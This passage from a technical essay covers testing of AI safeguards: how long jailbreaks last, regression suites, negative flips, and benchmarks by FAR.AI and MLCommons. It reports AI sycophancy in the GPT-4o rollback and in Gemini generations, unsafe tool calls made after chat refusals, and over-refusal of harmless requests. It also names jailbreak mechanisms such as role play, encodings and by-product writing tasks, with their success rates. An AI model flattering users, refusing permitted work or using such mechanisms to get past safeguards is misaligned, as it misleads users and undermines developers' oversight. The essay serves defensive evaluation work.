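The publisher of the detective chatbot could do the same when a reader reports the newspaper prompt. Blocking only newspapers would be like an incomplete patch, so the publisher would look for other writing tasks that reveal the name before releasing a fix. This is harder than finding related bugs in code, where a programmer can usually read the code and see the mistake. The publisher has to guess the mistake from the chatbot's behaviour, and if it guesses wrong, it will search the wrong prompts.

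A clean result from one search method is weak evidence that a program has no flaws left. Alexopoulos and colleagues recount how one researcher used fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, to find a batch of flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that handles USB devices in 2017, and then another batch in 2019. Another team later used a different technique to find more flaws in versions that people had already fuzzed extensively.

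### Measuring how long jailbreaks last

Survival analysis would suit jailbreaks because many of them still work when a study ends. Suppose testers find ten techniques that work on a model's original release and retest them on each of four later releases. Two stop working at release 1 and one at release 2. Two others still work at release 2, but the testers don't try them again after that. Two more stop working at release 3, and the last three still work at release 4.

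The obvious calculation is to average the lifetimes that have ended:

(1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3) ÷ 5 = 2.0 releases

This is too short, because it leaves out the three techniques that lasted longest and the two that had survived two releases when testing stopped. The Kaplan–Meier method, which Ablon and Bogart used for their exploits, counts each technique for as long as someone is testing it. At each release, n is the number of techniques under test and d is the number that stop working. The estimated share that survives up to a given release is then

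S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one term for each release so far.

| Release | Under test (n) | Stopped working (d) | Survived this release | Survival so far (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3/3 | 0.42 |

Survival falls below one half at release 3, so the median lifetime is three releases. Nobody can calculate the full mean yet, because some techniques still work, but the area under the survival curve gives the average over the first four releases:

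1 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.42 = 2.92 releases

The true mean is at least this long if the survival estimates are right. The estimates are rough because they come from only ten techniques, and the final one, 0.42, has a standard error of about 0.18.

The two techniques that the testers dropped also add some uncertainty. Survival at release 3 would be 3/10 if both had stopped working at that point and 5/10 if both had continued to work. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 0.42 assumes that they would have done about as well as the techniques that stayed in the tests. That is reasonable if the testers ran out of time and dropped two at random. But if they dropped the two that looked most outdated, the estimate is probably too high, because those techniques were more likely to fail soon. The easiest solution is to keep testing every technique, including those that seem obsolete.

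Comparisons between types of jailbreak can also mislead testers. Li and Paxson found that the median lifetime was 230 days for a common flaw in database queries and 781 days for buffer overflows, a kind of memory error. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant differences between types within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. Some types occur more often in projects where flaws of all types last longer. Likewise, role-play jailbreaks might seem to outlast ciphers only because they are more common on models whose developers are slow to fix any jailbreak.

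### Where the comparison with software fails

A jailbreak often has no equivalent of the commit that introduced a software flaw. The detective chatbot could reveal the murderer as soon as it learned the plot, and it is vulnerable because nobody taught it to refuse the newspaper prompt. Some software flaws are also omissions. Of the security fixes that Li and Paxson collected, 22.8% only added lines, presumably often to supply a missing check, and their method couldn't date those flaws. For a model, the best substitute for finding the commit is to run the jailbreak on copies from each stage of training, as Labunets did when tracing the refusal direction in OLMo 2. This can show when the model started or stopped refusing the request, but not which training examples were responsible.

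The median security fix in Li and Paxson's data involved seven lines, and 59% of the fixes changed only one function. After such a small change, a developer knows that the rest of the program is the same as before. A model has no such lines to repair, and retraining it can change its response to any prompt, so a fix for one jailbreak may weaken the defence against another.

A jailbreak's success rate can also vary between releases, for example from 30% of attempts to 5%, whereas a software flaw is either in the code or not, even if exploits for it are unreliable. Testers therefore have to decide what rate counts as working before they calculate lifetimes. In Franco's results, one-shot persuasion succeeded on 3.00% of attempts with Opus 4.8, 0.42% with Fable 5 and 7.63% with Fable 5.1. With a threshold of 1%, the technique stopped working on Fable 5 and returned on Fable 5.1, but with a threshold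 of 0.1% it worked on all three. The usual Kaplan–Meier calculation allows each technique to end only once, so testers also need a rule for techniques that return. Alexopoulos and colleagues count a vulnerability's lifetime from its first introduction to its last fix, including any gap between.

A low success rate also makes it easy to record an ending that never happened. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, the chance that ten attempts in a row all fail is

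0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

so a tester who tries it ten times on each release will probably conclude that it has stopped working when it hasn't. It takes 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

Finally, one round of retraining can end many jailbreaks at once. In the example with ten techniques, the two that stopped working at release 3 may have stopped because of a single change to the training data. The standard error of 0.18 assumes that they stopped independently, so the real uncertainty is larger, and testing more techniques on the same four releases would reduce it only partly. Because retraining can end many jailbreaks together, past lifetimes are also a poor guide to the next release. In software, the risk of a flaw ending stayed roughly constant over thousands of days of small changes, but four point releases built on the same weights are weak evidence of how many jailbreaks will survive a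 new generation trained from scratch.

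## How regression testing works for software and for models

The remote login program OpenSSH regained an old flaw after being safe from it for 14 years. Its server gives each visitor a limited time to log in, 120 seconds by default, and runs an alarm routine when the time is up. In 2006, Mark Dowd reported that this routine could interrupt the program in the middle of other work and call functions that are unsafe to run at that point (CVE-2006-5051). The developers added a guard that made the routine exit instead. *regreSSHion* (2024), a report by the security company Qualys, describes how a revision of the logging code accidentally removed the guard in October 2020. Qualys found the revived flaw (CVE-2024-6387) in 2024. It could let an attacker take full control of a Linux server without logging in.

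In *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem*, a post to a public mailing list, the developer who made the mistake explained that two lines got lost during the merge of a change of about 500 lines (Miller, 2025). Developers review nearly every change to OpenSSH, but nobody reviews it again after the merge. The two lines existed only in the portable version, for systems other than OpenBSD, and just two people manage that version, according to *Followup on Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* (de Raadt, 2025).

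A regression test is a check that developers repeat on each new version to make sure that something still works. Ullrich (2024), in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, notes that old vulnerabilities come back when developers add no test for the fix. Replaying an attack would have been a poor test for the OpenSSH flaw. Qualys knew of no successful attack on the original 2006 flaw, so developers probably had none to store. The attack that Qualys eventually built needed about 10,000 tries on average to hit the right moment. A single try would miss the flaw 99.99% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would take about 30,000 tries, or ten hours at the rate Qualys used.

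A better test would check whether the alarm routine can ever call an unsafe function, which is the underlying mistake. Readers discussing LWN's *Serious vulnerability fixed with OpenSSH 9.8* (2024) suggested such automatic checks, though one objected that they would also reject some harmless programs. The test would have to run on the portable version. OpenBSD has had a safer logging function since 2001, so the program was never vulnerable there, with or without the guard.

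### Rerunning every test or choosing some

The simplest policy is to rerun every test on every version, but this can be slow. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold put the cost of regression testing at up to half the cost of maintaining software and proposed a way to skip tests that a change can't affect.

Their method first records the path each test takes through the old program. It then compares the old and new programs step by step from the beginning. Wherever the two first differ, it selects all the tests that reached that point. One of their examples is a small procedure that averages the numbers in a file. Its three tests use an empty file, a file with an invalid number and a file with valid numbers. If a programmer changes the line that checks whether a number is valid, the method selects the last two tests and skips the empty-file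 test, which never reaches that line.

The method selected an average of 55.6% of the tests for seven small programs of 141 to 512 lines. For a program of about 49,000 lines from an internet game, it selected only 4.8% of 1,035 tests and saved 82–93% of the testing time. Large programs have more parts that a given change doesn't touch.

Rothermel and Harrold proved that their method is safe, meaning it never skips an existing test that would reveal a fault. The proof assumes that only the code has changed. If a test follows the same path through the same code under the same conditions, it must give the same result, so running it again would reveal nothing new.

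Choosing even fewer tests can leave a fault undetected. For one faulty version of a small program, 4,658 tests ran the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. A tester who picked one of these tests at random would have had a 0.064% chance of finding it.

Testers can also run everything but put the most promising tests first, such as those that failed recently or cover new code. One measure of a good order is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For n tests and m faults, it is

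APFD = 1 − (sum of the positions at which each fault is first found) ÷ (n × m) + 1 ÷ (2n)

Suppose a suite has ten tests, and the seventh and ninth each reveal a different fault. The APFD is 1 − 16/20 + 1/20 = 0.25. Moving those two tests to the front raises it to 1 − 3/20 + 1/20 = 0.90. The suite finds the same faults in either order, but with the new order the developer learns of them sooner and can stop a bad release earlier.

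### Why selection fails for a retrained model

A retrained model has no equivalent of the untouched parts of a program. Every prompt passes through the same layers, and training can adjust weights in all of them. Some models send each token through only part of the network, but they still have components that every token uses. Every test therefore takes a changed path, and Rothermel and Harrold's rule would select the whole suite.

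Choosing tests by subject isn't safe either. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a developer who trains a model only on science questions and reruns only the science tests could miss this change.

Selection still works for the separate programs around a model. If the publisher of the detective chatbot changes only the scan that looks for the murderer's name in replies, it can run the new scan on stored replies without querying the chatbot. After retraining the chatbot, it needs new replies because the stored ones are out of date.

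### Knowing the right answer

A test also needs an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is right. For the averaging procedure, the oracle is a number that someone worked out in advance. But for many programs nobody knows the right output, or there are too many right outputs to list. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that machine learning breaks traditional testing's assumptions that the same input always gives the same output and that there is a clear standard for judging it.

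A chatbot can refuse a request in many ways, so a test that compares its reply with a stored refusal would often fail good answers. Safety testers therefore usually rely on a judge to assess replies. Judges can disagree widely, as Franco's did, so changing the judge between two releases can look like a change in the model.

Testers have two partial ways around the problem. In the first, metamorphic testing, they check a relation between outputs instead of each output alone. For example, if the detective chatbot refuses to name the murderer in English, it should also refuse in Welsh. A tester can spot a mismatch without writing a reference answer in either language. But the chatbot would also pass if it revealed the name in both languages.

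In differential testing, testers run two versions on the same inputs and look at where the outputs differ. This leaves people far fewer answers to read. But it treats the old version as the standard, so if both versions name the murderer in response to the newspaper prompt, the comparison shows nothing wrong.

Sometimes the correct response to a test changes. Rothermel and Harrold call a test obsolete if it no longer agrees with the new specification, and their method requires testers to remove such tests first. If the publisher decides that readers who have finished the novel may discuss the ending, a test that still expects a refusal in that case would report a regression where there is none. A developer that revises its policy on a topic such as security research must also check its stored tests for obsolete ones.

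### Tests that pass and fail at random

Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code, perhaps because the result depends on timing or a network connection. Google reported in 2016 that about 1.5% of its test runs gave a flaky result, and that almost 16% of its tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. With so many false alarms, programmers may start to ignore failures, including real ones.

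A common remedy is to run a failed test again. Google let its programmers mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. That makes sense when a random failure says nothing about the product. For a language model, though, the randomness is part of the product, because users get randomly sampled answers too. Suppose a jailbreak works on 10% of attempts. The chance that it works three times in a row is

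0.1³ = 0.1%

so under Google's rule the model would pass 99.9% of the time. A safety test should do the opposite and repeat the attempts that the model refused.

### Testing the tests

A suite in which every test passes may be a sign of good software or of weak tests. Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, helps to tell which. A tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small error into each, for example by deleting a line or replacing "less than" with "greater than". It then runs the suite on every copy, or mutant. The result is

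mutation score = mutants that fail at least one test ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

If a tool makes 20 mutants, two of which behave just like the original, and the suite catches 12 of the other 18, the score is 12 ÷ 18, or 67%. The six it doesn't catch show the programmer where tests are missing.

The OpenSSH mistake resembled a mutation because it deleted a guard. Before 2020, anyone could have deleted those lines from a copy of the portable version and run the test suite. If every test had still passed, the developers would have known that no test covered the fix.

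One could do the same with a model by training a copy without the refusal examples for a known jailbreak, then checking whether the safety suite fails it. This takes far more work than deleting a line of code and is less exact, because the copy may still learn to refuse the jailbreak from other examples. In that case, it is just as safe as the original and the suite should pass it. Another option is to weaken a copy's refusals directly, as König and colleagues did with their teacher models.

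Even a suite that scores well becomes less useful for finding new faults. Programmers fix the bugs it catches, so later runs catch fewer, and the bugs that remain are the ones its tests can't find. In *Software Testing Techniques*, the software engineer Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox, comparing these bugs to insects that survive a pesticide.

This effect is probably stronger for models, because a developer can train directly on the prompts in the suite. But a test that hasn't failed for years can still be worth keeping. A good test for the 2006 OpenSSH flaw would have passed on every version for 14 years and then caught the mistake in October 2020.

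### Negative flips

For a model update, the basic unit of regression is the negative flip, an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose the publisher sends 1,000 requests for the murderer's name to two versions of the detective chatbot, which should refuse them all:

| | New version refuses | New version reveals the name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
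| Old version refuses | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version reveals the name | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both versions are right 90% of the time, but they differ on 100 requests, and 50 of those are negative flips. The negative flip rate is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%. The two kinds of flip cancel out in the accuracy:

new accuracy = old accuracy + positive flip rate − negative flip rate = 90% + 5% − 5% = 90%

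The same two accuracies are consistent with any number of negative flips from 0 to 100, so a change in accuracy gives only a lower limit on how much a model's behaviour changed. When a score changes by 8 percentage points, the average in Fan and colleagues' audit, at least 8% of the items must have flipped.

Random sampling also causes flips. If two identical versions each refuse any given request with 90% probability, independently each time, the expected share of negative flips is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Testers should therefore run the old version against itself first, and they can use paired statistics to judge whether negative flips outnumber positive ones by more than chance would explain.

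The idea came from work on simpler models. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues showed that people who rely on a model can do worse after an update that makes it more accurate, because they have learned when to trust the old version and the new one makes different mistakes. Yan and colleagues, at Amazon, introduced the term "negative flip" in 2021 for image classifiers. They reduced negative flips by training the new model to agree with the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had classified correctly. Xie and colleagues found the same problem in text classifiers that year.

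In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple applied the idea to large language models. They trained a small add-on, called a compatibility adapter, to keep an updated model closer to its predecessor. The adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2. That work concerned performance on ordinary tasks. For safeguards, a developer would also have to avoid preserving the old model's harmful answers, as happened with Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model.

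### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually candid account of how the update got through testing.

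OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The changes may have interacted, and detecting an interaction requires testing changes together as well as separately, as a two-by-two experiment does.

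| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Did not exist in the launch process |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users seeking direct help with harm. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that research part of the launch process. The trial with users was also a poor way to detect this fault, since users may well give better ratings to a model that flatters them.

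OpenAI weighed the good numbers against the experts' unease and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. To limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

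Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some users, and said it would explain the known limitations of even small updates. The new tests should catch this fault if it returns, while the other promises matter more for faults that nobody has written a test for yet.

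### Sycophancy across three generations of Gemini

Google's Gemini models also became more sycophantic for a time, according to *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026). Keough sent the same 350 prompts to eight models from three generations. Some prompts contained false claims, some sought approval for bad behaviour, and some demanded praise. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic validation). With no added instructions, the average score was 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for generation 2.5 and 2.01 for generation 3.0.

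The increase was especially large for prompts that demanded praise. Without added instructions, generation 2.0 declined or corrected the user in 72.0% of its answers to these prompts, generation 2.5 in 43.1% and generation 3.0 in 63.1%. Comparing only generations 2.0 and 3.0 would show a drop of 8.9 percentage points and hide the 28.9-point drop from 2.0 to 2.5. The study doesn't establish why sycophancy rose or fell, and the generations include models of different sizes, which may account for some of the change.

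The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight models under test, which could have biased the scores towards generation 3.0. But DeepSeek V3, a judge from another developer, scored all three generations about half a point lower, so this bias is unlikely to explain the pattern. The exact scores are less reliable. Keough and four other people, three of them relatives, rated 73 of the answers, and their severity scores correlated only weakly with the judge's (0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement). The software could also switch to a different judge model when it reached a usage limit, and it didn't record which model scored each answer.

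Keough's results also show how a pass/fail test can miss a regression. The study counted an answer as a pass if the model declined or challenged the request, and 18.8% of all answers passed despite scoring 3 or more for sycophancy. One such answer declined to support a false tax claim but warmly praised the spirit behind it. A later version of the model could flatter users much more in such answers without lowering the pass rate.

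A short instruction to put truth before agreement reduced the average sycophancy score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. When Keough pooled the answers with and without such instructions, the rise in sycophancy from generation 2.0 to 2.5 shrank from 0.74 points to 0.40. A developer who tests only with a protective system prompt could miss much of a regression in the underlying model, and business customers who write their own system prompts would be the first to encounter it.

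## What a safety regression suite must contain

A safety regression suite starts with an archive of jailbreaks that worked on earlier model versions. Replaying them takes little time and can catch a lost fix, as a good test would have done for the OpenSSH flaw. But a new version may resist every stored prompt and still have the weaknesses those prompts exploited. The suite must therefore pair each archived jailbreak with new variants, the same attack in other languages and formats, and similar but harmless requests. The developer also has to search for jailbreaks that are not yet in the archive.

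### The archive entry

A good entry lets someone who wasn't involved repeat the attack years later and judge the result in the same way. For the detective chatbot's newspaper prompt, it might look like this:

| Field | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DET-0007 |
| Attack | Ask for the village newspaper's front page from the morning after the arrest (exact wording stored separately) |
| Counts as success | A person finds the murderer's name in the reply |
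| Affected versions | 1.0 (18 of 20 attempts) and 1.1 (17 of 20); not 2.0 (0 of 20) |
| Settings | Standard system prompt, no scan of replies, default sampling, English text, no tools |
| Policy | No reader may learn the ending |
| Severity | Low, assessed March 2026 |
| Weakness class | Writing tasks that reveal the name as a by-product (provisional) |
| Fix | 100 newspaper prompts with safe answers, added to the training data for 2.0 |
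| Evidence of the fix | 100 of 100 trained prompts and 60 of 100 untrained variants kept the secret |
| Status | Partly fixed |

The identifier never changes, even if the publisher later decides that the newspaper and the inspector's diary exploit the same weakness. The class has a separate field because it is a guess about why the attack works, and the publisher may revise it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sorts attacks by how they work into eight categories and 17 narrower types, and assigns each attack to the type that fits its main mechanism. This makes it easy to see which types a suite covers, but a compound attack, such as one that combines role play with an encoding, has to go under a single type.

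Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find the jailbreak. The total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

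A severity rating needs a date because a jailbreak's severity can change. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Severity can also rise, because a more capable successor may give much better help in response to the same prompt.

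The policy field keeps obsolete tests out of the results. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code. A stored test that requires a refusal for that task would report a regression even though Anthropic had only changed its rules.

Evidence of a fix should include what the developer tested and which part of the system changed. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that when Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, a new classifier blocked "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. That is good evidence about one technique, but it provides little information about related techniques or how the model would respond without the classifier.

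### Fresh variants

A developer may have patched the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak, so testers need new prompts that work in the same way. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took mechanisms from public jailbreaks and wrote new prompts around them. Their collection has 67 components: 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 encodings and other conversions, and six scripted follow-up messages. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

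A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's qualified. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 and 231 did. Both sets succeeded on much the same subjects, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak spots more efficiently rather than found different ones.

A developer could draw a new random sample for every release. Two samples of 1,000 from 100 million combinations would have, on average,

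1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.01

combinations in common, so training on one sample's exact prompts wouldn't cover the next. But both samples would use the same 67 components, and a model that had learned to resist those might still fail against a 68th.

Testers should also confirm that each variant worked on the old version, because otherwise its failure on the new version isn't evidence of a fix. A single success isn't enough. If every variant works half the time and testers keep those that worked once, about half of those will fail on the next try even against the unchanged old version, which would look like a 50% improvement. Testers can avoid this mistake by rerunning the variants on the old version when they test the new one.

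### Held-out tests and contamination

Once a developer trains a model on an attack, passing a test on that attack no longer shows that the weakness class is fixed, because the model may have learned to resist only that prompt. To avoid this problem, called contamination, the suite must include a held-out set of attack variants that nobody uses for training.

Suppose the publisher trains version 2.0 of the detective chatbot on 100 newspaper prompts and holds out 100 variants, all of which reliably revealed the name in version 1.0.

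| Requests | Used in training | Secret kept by version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper front pages | Yes | 100 of 100 |
| Newspaper front pages, new wording | No | 38 of 40 |
| Diaries and trial transcripts | No | 18 of 30 |
| Crosswords and other writing tasks | No | 4 of 30 |

Version 2.0 passes 100% of the trained items and 60% of the held-out ones. Pooling them gives a misleading score:

(100 + 60) ÷ 200 = 80%

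If the publisher had trained on 900 newspaper prompts and got the same held-out results, the pooled score would be

(900 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 96%

although the chatbot would be no safer. Only the held-out result is evidence about the class, and it shows that 40% of the variants still work.

Even the 60% depends on what the publisher chose to hold out. If it had held out only reworded newspaper prompts, the score would have been 95% and the weakness would have looked almost fixed. The breakdown shows that the training covered newspapers, helped somewhat with other documents from the story and barely affected anything else. A developer should therefore hold out whole techniques as well as individual prompts, and report the two scores separately.

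The publisher might now add the 40 failures to its training data and find that version 2.1 passes the entire held-out set. But those 40 items are now training data, so the publisher needs a new held-out set before it can draw conclusions about the class. This is another instance of the pesticide paradox. The old items should stay in the archive to detect whether a later version loses the fix, each labeled with the first version trained on it.

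A held-out set also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between candidates. Suppose ten candidate versions would each keep the secret on 60% of all possible variants, and the publisher releases whichever version scores best on a sample of 100 variants. Each score has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 67.5% on average through luck. A developer can avoid this by using one held-out set to choose the candidate and another to test it.

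Reusing safety data carries contamination into later model generations. For example, Olmo 3 was trained on WildJailbreak, so that dataset can no longer measure how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

### Matched harmless requests

A model can pass every jailbreak test by refusing anything unusual. Each attack in the suite therefore needs a harmless request in the same form:

| | Plain question | Newspaper front page |
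|---|---|---|
| Would reveal the ending | Who is the murderer? | The morning after the arrest |
| Harmless | Who is the inspector? | The morning after the flower show |

The chatbot should keep the secret in the top row and help fully in the bottom one. If it won't write about the flower show, the publisher has taught it to avoid newspapers rather than to protect the ending. The plain questions help too, because a chatbot that refuses both harmless requests is too cautious in general.

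Filters need the same check. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks. The two models have the same weights, and the blogger attributed the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Other languages, formats and tools

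A fix that a developer trains and tests only in English chat may fail in other languages or outside chat. Existing tests have similar gaps. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists ordinary safety tests in English, French and Chinese, but jailbreak tests only in English. Cisco (2026) criticises several widely used safety benchmarks for sending only one message per conversation, which understates the risk from attackers who keep trying.

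Tool use needs its own tests because a model can cause harm without writing anything harmful. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears once in plain chat and twice with tools available, such as one that starts a wire transfer. Five open models refused 44–76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10–52% led it to make an unsafe tool call when it had tools and ordinary prompting. The tool prompts were worded differently from the chat prompts because they named particular tools, which may explain part of the difference in behavior.

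The researchers judged tool calls with 20 fixed rules instead of a judge model. One rule type, for example, flags calls that lack a required approval. Fixed rules suit version comparisons because they produce the same result every time, and these wrongly flagged only 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs. But the rate of unsafe calls can be misleading. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of the five models, but it used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A successor that used tools more readily could therefore appear to have lost a safeguard that Command R 7B never had.

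Adding all these versions makes a suite very large. Testing FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on all 360 harmful requests would require 540,000 conversations per model. FAR.AI instead tried each combination on a few requests and ran the full set only for the combinations that did well. This works for finding reliable jailbreaks, but a regression suite that used the same shortcut could drop an attack that succeeds only occasionally.

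### Searching for new jailbreaks

An archive and its variants cover only techniques someone has already thought of, so the suite also needs adaptive tests. Timm and colleagues left these out of the first version of their standard because each search is expensive. They note, however, that adaptive methods can succeed against well-defended models where fixed prompts stop making progress.

To compare versions, the developer should run the search twice. One run uses the same attacker model, instructions and budget as last time, so that a change in the result points to the model under test. The other uses the best attacker available, because real attackers will also have improved. Without the first run, the result would be as hard to interpret as Franco's result for Fable 5.1.

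Any jailbreak that the search finds should get an archive entry, with results for older versions as well as the new one.

### Describing the system under test

A test result applies only to the complete system tested, so the developer has to record everything that could affect an answer: the weights, system prompt, filters, tools, sampling settings and, for models that reason before answering, how much reasoning the tester allowed. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. In the tool-use experiments, replacing a neutral system prompt with one that included safety reminders cut the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3.

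Each test record should state how strict the filter was as well as its name, because a developer can change the strictness. Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block more borderline requests on Fable 5 than on earlier models and warned that their behaviour may change over time. When a classifier sends a request to another model, the record should also show which model answered, because a tester would otherwise look for the fault in the wrong model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

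Testing with and without filters shows which layer changed. Suppose the publisher runs the same attacks on two versions of its chatbot, both alone and with the scan that looks for the murderer's name in replies. These ASRs are invented:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 20% | 50% |
| Chatbot with the scan | 2% | 2% |

Readers are equally safe from spoilers with either version only because the scan now catches 96% of the leaks instead of 90%. The game studio that licenses the chatbot without the scan gets a product that leaks many more spoilers, and testing the chatbot and scan together would not reveal this. Testing the chatbot alone would miss a scan that had stopped working.

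Developers can easily run both tests, and Anthropic offers customers both configurations, as Fable and Mythos. Outsiders usually get only the filtered system. FAR.AI tested closed models through their developers' services, so its results can't show whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

When a business builds on someone else's model, the provider's updates can change how its product behaves without any change to its own code, as Zhou points out. The business needs to know when the model changes and to rerun its tests each time.

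### Storing dangerous material

A suite for real safeguards would hold working jailbreaks, harmful requests and sometimes the answers, which may be the most dangerous part. Publishing all this would help attackers and contaminate the tests. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, templates and code for both reasons. It publishes its methods, scoring rules and overall results, and keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. A member organisation has already reviewed the attacks.

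MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all models. For child sexual exploitation, safety experts advised that results for individual models would help organisations that respond to abuse. MLCommons plans to release these results once it can give margins of error.

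Inside a company, access to the test suite should depend on a person's job. The people who write safety training data need to know how an attack works, but they shouldn't see the held-out variants, because they may favor the examples they remember even when they are trying to fix the general problem. A separate evaluation team can hold the variants and return only scores and a description of the failure. The company must also keep its test logs out of future training data, or the held-out set will leak into training by accident.

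Outside testers can leak a test just by running it, because a company may keep the prompts sent to its servers. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The October 2026 benchmark is the most complete public attempt at several of these parts. It uses 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects, and sends every request to eight models both plainly and in jailbreak form. The main result is the difference between the two, which MLCommons calls the resilience gap:

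resilience gap = unsafe answers under attack − unsafe answers to plain requests

Averaging over all subjects hides most of what the attacks did:

| Subject | Plain requests | Under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
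| All 11 subjects | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

The subjects that models refused most reliably when asked directly had the largest gaps. Role play and ready-made templates succeeded most often, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that put the request inside a structured format, at 32.8%. Encodings and other surface changes to the text succeeded 12–15% of the time.

In MLCommons' tests, three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Yet Struppek and colleagues got past V4-Pro's safeguards every time with one old public jailbreak. Both results could be right, because the two groups asked about different harms and an average over 11 attacks can hide one that nearly always works. Readers can't check whether it did, because MLCommons doesn't publish results for each attack on each model.

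The automated judge is another weakness. On human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have called at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, and under attack it called only 18.65% unsafe. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so its error rate on the full benchmark is unknown.

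MLCommons keeps the benchmark's attacks private, but it took the underlying requests from a public practice set, so developers could have trained on those requests. It plans to switch to a private set. The benchmark also does not compare a model with its predecessor, because the selection rules allow only one model per developer in each of two size classes.

### Public archives and renewable tests

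Public archives, by contrast, let anyone repeat a test but also let any developer train on it. JailbreakBench, for example, requires people who submit results to share their attack prompts. BenchRisk, a study cited by MLCommons, found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

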